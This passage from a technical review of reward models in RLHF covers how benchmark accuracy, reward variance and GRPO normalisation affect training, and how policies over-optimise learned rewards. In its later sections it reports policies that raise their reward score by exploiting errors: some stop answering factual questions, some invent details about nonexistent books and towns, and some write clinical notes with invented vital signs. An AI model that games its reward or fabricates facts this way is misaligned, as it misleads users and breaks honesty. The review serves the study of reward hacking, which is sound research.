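| Skywork 27B, first generation | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models failed to improve the policy, though the margins of error are about 10 points, so they may not have harmed it either. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last. The best policy led the untrained Llama by 38 points, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two.

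Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best among the measures that Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose slightly, to 0.80, when they used only a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Among these leading reward models, those that scored higher on the first RewardBench tended to produce policies with lower Arena scores.

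With nine reward models, though, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Much of the correlation also comes from the two Athene models, which Frick and several co-authors had helped to develop. On the hard prompts in the table, the correlation is 0.71 for all nine models and 0.28 without those two. Using DPO also limits the evidence, because the policies were not repeatedly updated to raise the reward model's score.

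The project also tested whether reward models can distinguish between responses from the same language model, which matters for every kind of training. Four models each wrote 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions, and the researchers paired correct answers with incorrect ones. ArmoRM, which had scored 97.3% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, preferred the correct answer in 71% of pairs for competition maths and 54% for Python programming. Guessing would give 50%. Later models may well do better, given their gains on RM-Bench, but the drop shows how much accuracy depends on how the benchmark's builders chose the wrong answers.

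### Ten reward models with known flaws

Because human votes are expensive, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a reward model in their place in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one model's scores as the true measure of quality and the other nine models as imperfect proxies for it. Repeating this with each model as the standard gave 90 pairs.

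For every combination, the researchers compared two policies, one trained on the standard itself and one trained on the imperfect copy:

$$\frac{\text{true gain from training on the imperfect reward model}}{\text{true gain from training on the standard}}$$

If training on the standard raises the true score from 1 to 3, and training on the copy raises it to 2.5, the ratio is 0.75. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench prompts had a correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 41% (0.64 squared) of the variation in the PPO results. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies.

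Accuracy would determine the outcome if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Wen and colleagues consider the case in which a score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. The share of a score advantage that is real then depends only on the accuracy *a*:

$$\text{real share}=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, half of any advantage in score is real, and at 90% accuracy, about nine tenths of it is. Some of the ten reward models in the experiments did not fit this curve, presumably because their errors followed patterns that a policy could exploit. Published reward models differ in their base models and data as well as in the amount of label noise, so accuracy is probably an even poorer guide to their usefulness in training than it was for these ten.

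The team also varied the test sets to see which kind of accuracy is most informative. For PPO, the most useful pairs had a very good response and a middling one, while for best-of-N they had a middling response and a poor one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model soon has to rank mostly good responses. Rewriting the test prompts so that they no longer matched the training prompts weakened the correlation for PPO. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised it from 0.64 to 0.67 on a rank-based measure. Taking the test responses from the policy itself gave no consistent benefit.

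The last result is unexpected because *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's responses differ substantially from the policy's own, which are the only ones the reward model scores in training. The result and the warning are compatible if the responses in Wen and colleagues' test sets were similar enough to one another. The 2025 paper also proves that accuracy does not measure reward variance, which is how much the scores of a policy's own responses vary.

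### Attempts at better predictors in 2026

Some ranking errors do no harm in training. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt score 3.0 on average, and the reward model gives 1.5 to the better of two test responses and 2.0 to the worse one. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but both scores are below average, so training would make both responses less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *harm-aware accuracy*, which counts an item as correct if the worse response scores below the better response or below the policy's average.

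There is even a proof that an error in the reward model can help training. If a policy often writes a mediocre response and rarely an excellent one, an accurate reward can first make the mediocre response more likely and keep the policy writing it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score avoids this delay.

To test the new measure, the researchers trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, three times, and used ArmoRM as the standard of quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation with the gains above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The results were similar when they measured accuracy on REWARDBENCH 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies instead of ArmoRM. ArmoRM has its own biases, but they are unlikely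 to explain the weak correlations, since the second judge gave similar results.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can account for an individual user's preferences, and reports predicting training results better than two earlier personalised benchmarks. Its rank correlation is 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with at most 0.14 for the others. However, these values suggest that the comparison included only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

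Generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. *R-Align* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which perform about equally well on three benchmarks, including REWARDBENCH 2. Each provided the rewards for training the same 8B policy under the same conditions. Although the reward rose steadily in both runs, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

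### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

A reward model must be reasonably accurate to be useful in training. As the benchmark scores of Malik and colleagues' corrupted models fell from 42.0 to 6.1, the gain from PPO shrank to nothing and then became a loss of 16 points. A developer can therefore use a benchmark to discard weak candidates and, for best-of-N with a modest model, to choose among the good ones.

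A benchmark lead of five or ten points is a poor reason to choose one decent reward model over another for reinforcement learning. Model family and training prompts mattered more in the PPO runs, and benchmark scores don't account for either. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses also can't show how the reward model will judge responses that training has yet to produce. The most direct check is a short trial run with each of two or three candidates, followed by a blind comparison of the resulting policies' answers to the developer's own prompts. This takes far longer than running REWARDBENCH 2, which takes about eight minutes for an 8B model, but it tests the reward model on the developer's own policy and task.

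## Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model can rank a policy's responses perfectly and the policy can still learn very little from it, because reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. The case for training with a downloaded reward model depends on the scores of the policy's own responses being far enough apart, and on the gaps reflecting real differences in quality.

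### How close scores flatten the objective

For a single prompt, the reward variance of a policy's responses is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here *r̄* is the average score, and *y* and *y'* are two responses sampled independently from the policy. The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, since responses that the policy never generates don't affect it.

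The effect on training is easiest to see in a very simple policy, which has one adjustable number θ<sub>y</sub> for each possible response. The higher the number, the more probable the response. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that raises the average score fastest:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses equally often. Two reward models rank them identically and give them the same average score, 0.5, but one model spreads its scores widely and the other doesn't.

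| Response | Wide score | Gradient | Narrow score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.2 | −0.075 | 0.497 | −0.00075 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.025 | 0.499 | −0.00025 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.501 | 0.00025 |
| D (best) | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.503 | 0.00075 |

The gaps between the narrow scores are 1/100 the size of the gaps between the wide scores, so the variance is 1/10,000 as large (0.000005 versus 0.05) and the gradient is 1/100 as large. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the wide scores raise the probability of D from 25% to 26.9%, while the narrow scores raise it to 25.02%. Best-of-4 would return D with either reward model.

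A developer could fix the slow learning in this example by multiplying the learning rate by 100. That doesn't work if a reward model separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others, because the same rate applies to every prompt. It also doesn't help if the gaps between rewards are smaller than the reward model's errors.

### What the theorems state

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton, proves that the problem extends beyond this simple policy. For a language model that writes token by token, the time *t* needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount satisfies

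$$t\;\geq\;C\cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where *V* is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If *V* is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof first shows that low variance makes the gradient small. This isn't enough, because a small gradient could grow quickly once training begins. So the researchers also show that the higher derivatives are small, which keeps the gradient small for some time. The policy's parameters then barely move, and no measure of its output can change much, whether that is the reward model's score or true quality.

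For the simple policy with one number per response, the bound scales as *V*<sup>−1/2</sup>. This gives a factor of 100 in the example, consistent with the gradients.

Another theorem shows that for any simple starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but improves it fast. For example, if there are 1,000 possible responses, a reward model that puts the best one far above the rest and orders the other 999 backwards gets only 999 of 499,500 pairs right, or 0.2%. But the policy quickly learns to write the best response, provided it already writes it occasionally. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach fast and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful.

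The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a request for advice has two excellent kinds of answer, a firm recommendation and a set of questions. One reward model gives 1 to the recommendation and −1 to everything else, and another does the same for the questions. If a policy writes the recommendation half the time and the questions once in 10,000 responses, its reward variance is 1 under the first model and 0.0004 under the second. For a policy with those two frequencies swapped, the variances are swapped too.

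These results assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients averaged over every response the policy could generate, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The constant *C* depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters, and the bound weakens if this sensitivity grows a lot during training.

### A perfect ranking that taught slowly

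To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as true quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They trained five of the reward models on different mixes of the policy's own responses and responses from other language models. They made another by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which doesn't change how it ranks responses to the same prompt.

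They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, to put all the models on a common scale. Each model's total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help the policy learn which response is better.

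| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. This was partly by design, since the policy learned almost nothing from half of the prompts. The experiment shows that an accuracy test can't detect this fault, but not that accurate reward models tend to have it. The result for the unaltered ArmoRM is more informative. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer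 training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

The researchers also calculated how well each property predicted the gain in true quality after one epoch. They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with a policy that had first learned to imitate good answers from the reward models' training set, and with a GRM model in place of ArmoRM as the standard. "Combined" is the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of response.

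| Policy and standard of quality | Variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, other responses | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, ArmoRM | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B, ArmoRM | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, other starting data, ArmoRM | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, GRM | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

The correlation of 0.83 for variance is by far the highest of the four, and each row covers only six reward models. The shrunken ArmoRM also lowers the correlations for accuracy, because it had perfect accuracy but poor results. In the third row, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain less of the difference in their results. The combined measure did best in every row, which makes sense because variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy determines whether it moves in a good direction.

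Part of the effect comes from the scale of the reward models' scores. The researchers repeated the second experiment after rescaling the scores so that every reward model had the same average variance within prompts. The correlation for the original variance fell from 0.41 to 0.28, and the correlation for the combined measure fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

A benchmark made of other models' responses would have ranked the five trained reward models almost in reverse. The reward model trained only on such responses judged 76.2% of them correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's own, and it worked poorly as a reward for training the policy. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses, but all ten of their reward models were trained on the same data. The choice of test responses probably matters more when reward models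 come from different sources, as downloaded ones do.

Razin and colleagues also tried four downloaded reward models on several policies. The reward models agreed with ArmoRM's ranking for only 64% to 76% of responses from the three policies below, compared with 80% to 86% of responses from other models. The table shows the gain in ArmoRM's score after training with RLOO (before the slash) and GRPO (after it).

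| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 / 0.067 | 0.278 / 0.281 | 0.124 / 0.159 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 / 0.131 | 0.280 / 0.290 | 0.105 / 0.150 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 / 0.101 | 0.320 / 0.274 | 0.097 / 0.139 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 / 0.080 | 0.274 / 0.279 | 0.101 / 0.140 |

With RLOO, a different reward model performed best for each policy, though the lead for Pythia is within the margin of error. Variance and accuracy together explain which reward model was best for the two Llama policies, but not for Pythia, where GRM-Gemma led despite having the lowest variance of the four and no advantage in accuracy.

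### What changes when GRPO divides by the standard deviation

With GRPO's division, the wide and narrow reward models give the same advantages: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The division would also undo the thousandfold shrinking of ArmoRM's scores. Razin and colleagues reran under GRPO only the test with downloaded reward models, so they didn't check whether the shrunken model still taught slowly, though it probably wouldn't have.

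Even in the test they did rerun, the policy apparently wrote only two responses per prompt, as it had with RLOO. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the better-scoring response gets the same advantage whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10. On the Llama policies, the differences between reward models mostly shrank to within the margin of error. On Pythia, GRM-Gemma still produced almost twice the gain of GRM-Llama, although both ranked 70.0% of Pythia's responses correctly. Neither the size of the reward gaps nor overall accuracy can explain this difference in gains.

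When the policy rarely writes anything that the reward model would single out, the variance is low and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help. If the policy asks clarifying questions once in 10,000 responses, a group of eight includes such a response less than 0.1% of the time. In every other group, all the scores are equal, so all the advantages are zero. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update is still proportional to the standard deviation, whereas without the division it would be proportional to the variance. The claim that different policies need different reward models therefore partly holds under GRPO, but the claim that small gaps slow training mostly doesn't.

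The cost of the division is noise. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so noise here means errors that depend on irrelevant details of wording. As evidence that scores are noisy, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares the scores of ten reward models for a single response. Suppose that both reward models in the example score response A 0.01 too high and D 0.01 too low:

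| Response | Wide score | Advantage | Narrow score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0.21 | −1.34 | 0.507 | 1.40 |
| B | 0.40 | −0.46 | 0.499 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.501 | 0.20 |
| D (best) | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0.493 | −1.40 |

The wide reward model still pushes the policy in the right direction, but the narrow one now pushes it at full strength towards A, the worst response. Without the division, that push would have been only 0.007, a small error on a prompt from which the policy would have learned little anyway.

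*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a simple model in which a score is true quality plus independent noise. The variance in a group is then the variance of quality plus that of the noise, and GRPO scales the sum to 1 for every prompt. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, quality would account for 99.8% of the variance in the wide scores but less than 5% in the narrow ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum for the error in GRPO's estimated gradient. For a given amount of noise, halving either the reward variance or the number of responses per prompt doubles this minimum.

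Leaving out the division can help when the reward is a learned score. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the downloaded reward model Athene-RM-8B, sampling eight responses per prompt. Leaving out the division raised the policy's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judged its answers to general requests. On the creative writing prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the margins of error overlap. The division made little difference on maths problems with a reward of 0 or 1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which used a language model as the grader, also reports faster improvement without the division.

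But developers can't always drop the division by each group's standard deviation. In *GDPO* (2026), a policy learned to call software tools from separate rewards for correctness and format. With the division, 76.3% of its outputs had the correct format, and without it none did. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which removes the arbitrary scale of a reward model but keeps small differences in reward small. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation lists, where the reward for an item is the share of 40 people who named it. Under GRPO's usual division, an item that one person named can earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. The paper treats this as a worst case, and in its experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, dividing within each group improved the results.

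### Wide gaps between equally good answers

High reward variance is useful only if the differences in score reflect differences in quality. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), by Viswanathan and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asks for a sentence with the word "dense". One response describes a forest with trees so close together that little sunlight gets through. The other describes a forest floor under a layer of dense vegetation. Both are correct, but the first-generation Skywork 27B model scored them 33.1 and 8.0. A language model that graded them against a short list of requirements scored them 97.3 and 96.6.

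A teacher might slightly prefer the sentence about the trees because it shows what the word means, but that hardly justifies a gap of 25.1. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the same reward model gave 25.5 to a correct translation and 0.0 to a jumble of several languages. The gap between two good sentences was therefore about as large as the gap between a right answer and gibberish. Viswanathan and colleagues call reward models "too sensitive". They chose these examples to illustrate the fault, so the examples don't establish how common it is.

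RM-Gemma-2B shows the same problem over whole training runs. It had the highest reward variance of the four downloaded models on all three policies in the table, and its own score rose the most. On Llama 3.2 1B with RLOO, its score rose by 0.898, but the real gain, as measured by ArmoRM, was 0.274. Training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced a similar real gain, 0.278, although that model's own score rose by only 0.484. A developer can measure reward variance before training from a few thousand sampled responses without human labels, but needs labels to check whether the variance reflects real differences in quality.

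### Stretching scores and ranking responses

Multiplying all scores by a constant increases their variance but amplifies the noise equally, and it did not change the trends in preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues. They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between scores, or sampling more responses per prompt.

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) changes the spacing of the scores instead. For each group, the method replaces the scores with the highest-variance set that keeps the same average, stays within fixed limits and never reverses the order of two responses. The new scores take at most three distinct values. With limits of 0 and 1, both sets of scores in the example become 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the policy no longer learns that D is better than C.

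In tests with a Pythia policy and two GRM reward models, the method raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than ordinary GRPO. The paper attributes this to higher variance, but GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretching. The benefit must come from the new spacing between scores, which gives B and C advantages of −1 and 1 instead of −0.45 and 0.45.

Another option is to discard the scores and use only the ranking, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues do in *RRC* for generative reward models. In one version, the reward model compares the policy's responses with one another, and each response's reward is its number of wins. Four responses then get rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, however close they are in quality. In the other, the reward model compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, called anchors, and the reward is the number of wins against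 them.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 8-billion-parameter reward models, all from the same preference pairs. The results are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for policies that reason before answering:

| Source of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% |
| Single-score reward model | 33.2% |
| Generative model, probability of preferring the response | 35.8% |
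| Generative model, wins within the group | 38.7% |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 39.4% |
| Generative model, wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% |

The gain from 35.8% to 39.4% is the best evidence for ranking, because only the way of turning verdicts into rewards changes. The remaining 1.9 points come from running the reward model eight times instead of once. The experiment doesn't show whether ranking would also help with a single-score reward model, which can be as wrong about the order of responses as about the gaps between their scores.

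Within a group, neighbours in the ranking always differ by one win, so counting wins doesn't really reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that it does. One of the two "dense" sentences would still have to beat the other. Anchors allow ties. If both sentences beat the same anchors, they get the same reward, which doesn't push training towards either.

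## When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Maximising a downloaded reward model's score makes sense only if the policy's answers keep improving as the score rises. In experiments, the answers usually improve at first, but later their quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. Training past that point is called *over-optimisation*.

### How selection favours errors

In the simple case described earlier, a score is true quality plus an unrelated error. If each has a standard deviation of 1, and a model writes 16 responses and the user gets the highest-scoring one, its score will be about 2.5 points above average. Only 1.25 of those points are quality, and the rest are error, because a response that the reward model overrates is more likely to come first.

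Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error:

$$\text{real share of a score advantage}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This share stays the same no matter how strong the selection is, so errors of this kind waste effort but never lower quality. Quality falls only when errors get worse as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length without limit, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data.

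A few very large errors in the reward model can also raise scores without improving answers. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of bad response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that writes it once in 100 times has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 from the starting model, but its average score is 10 points higher. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.008 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen whenever the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The score can then grow without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero and quality stays at the starting model's level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, a weaker penalty instead leads to ever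 higher quality.

When Starling 7B, an open reward model, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores looked light-tailed. An automated search for overrated text also found nothing worth exploiting. The best sequence scored only 1.9 points above average, and writing it 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence while raising the average score by about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one older model, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

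### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues, like Wen and colleagues later, used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against the smaller models, using best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold model's score.

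The gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α is the initial benefit of optimisation and β the rate at which it wears off (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). Each method and reward model has its own values. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so *d* follows directly from N. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

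| Responses drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at *d* = α/2β = 2. Drawing 16 responses gives 90% of the possible gain, and the user would have to draw about 24 million to lose all of it, so best-of-N is hard to overdo by accident. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

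Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further. Its curve peaks at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, so a small decrease in β moves the peak much further out. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves it from a KL divergence of about 106 to about 403. Larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

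The experiment treats the gold model as right by definition, so it can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want. This limitation matters for a reward model trained mostly on labels from other AI systems.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's judgments and found that this curve fit with half the error of a quadratic curve.

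Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clear rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in quality from *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and the best of that many random draws is only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above average. Beyond a KL divergence of about log *M*, further optimisation has no information left to use.

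They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score from best-of-N grew with the square root of log *M*, as predicted, although plain log *M* fitted nearly as well. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from the 80,000 pairs of the first Skywork models to the 26 million of the second generation would raise this maximum by only about 22%. But better labels can help in ways the formula doesn't include. Log *M* is also unsuitable as a KL limit for reinforcement learning, where much of the KL divergence comes from changes that don't affect quality. The tests used only best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses.

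In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps with a mild KL penalty, and quality levelled off instead of collapsing. They measured quality as the average score of two second-generation Skywork models. In one run, quality peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the training score kept climbing. They use the term *rent* for the part of the score gain that isn't matched by a gain in quality. If the score rises by 2 standard deviations and quality by 1.2, then 40% of the gain is rent.

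The two reward models used for training were both 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The table also shows how each policy handled 300 simple factual questions. Before training, the Qwen policy got 41% right and left 10% unanswered, and the Llama policy got 35% right and left 21% unanswered.

| Policy | Reward model built on | Share of gain that is rent | Questions answered correctly | Left unanswered |
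|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% |

Policies trained on the Llama-based reward model mostly stopped answering questions and instead explained how to look up the answers. Those trained on the Qwen-based one kept answering, and when asked about books, laws and towns that don't exist, they invented details at least 97% of the time. A third of the last policy's gain in score was real as measured by the Skywork models, yet the policy had almost stopped answering factual questions. So an average quality score can hold steady while a policy loses an ability that users need. The Skywork models are also general reward models, so people might find less real improvement than the Skywork scores indicate. A separate language model judge agreed with the Skywork models on about 86%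 of test pairs.

### Rare errors that optimisation finds

A low average error on existing responses doesn't prevent any of this. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a simple case. A model writes a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The good response has a true value of 0 and a score of 0. The bad one has a true value of −1, but the reward model gives it 1. The score is exactly right for 99% of responses, and its mean squared error is 0.04. Under the ideal policy for this score, the share of bad responses depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β:

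| β | Bad responses after optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Their theorem limits the damage for any score. Let *V* be the variance of the score's error on a set of test responses. Let *C* be the largest factor by which any response is more common under the trained policy, the ideal policy, or a policy between the two, than in the test set. The loss compared with training on true quality is then at most

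$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,C\,V$$

In the example with β at 0.1, *V* is only 0.04, but *C* is almost 100. Low error is therefore a guarantee only if it is very low compared with how far training can shift the policy, or if the test set already contains the kinds of response that training will favour. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. In a short run, the policy may never produce the overrated response, in which case it can't learn to prefer it.

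The same thing happened in a test with clinical notes. A language model judge rewarded complete notes and so overrated those with invented vital signs, which the starting model seldom wrote. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the starting model, then trained the model on the judge's verdicts with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. When the eight notes came instead from a policy already optimised for the judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs, they covered what the judge got wrong, and the share fell to 1.0%.

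### A fixed reward model and a moving policy

A ready-made reward model never gets such corrections, even as the policy produces more text of kinds that were rare in the reward model's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that superficial signs of quality can dominate the score on such text.

The KL penalty also helps less with a downloaded reward model than with one trained in-house. OpenAI trained its early reward models largely on responses from the policy's predecessors, so keeping the policy close to its starting point also kept its responses close to the reward model's training data. The penalty still keeps the policy near its starting point when the reward model is downloaded, but that reward model was trained on other models' responses and may already be unreliable there.

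The standard remedy is to retrain the reward model in rounds on fresh preferences, much as Ziegler and colleagues did. If each of *k* rounds covers an equal part of the distance *d* and the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of β*d* log *k* over a single round. With β at 0.25 and *d* at 10, the second round adds 1.7 points, the third 1.0 and the fourth 0.7.

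Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence, though some over-optimisation remained, and the gains were small after the third round. Two choices made a clear difference:

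- Training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size.
- Restarting the policy from its original state each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model.

These models were tiny, and the gold model supplied the new labels for free. Someone who downloaded a reward model to avoid collecting preferences would lose its main advantage by retraining it. The second finding is still useful to them, because once a run has over-optimized its reward model, going back to an early checkpoint is safer than continuing with a better reward model.

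### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving away sooner, as ending the run early would have done. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Wang, Du and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a collapse. With a coefficient of 0.001, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. These were single runs, and even the largest fall was small.

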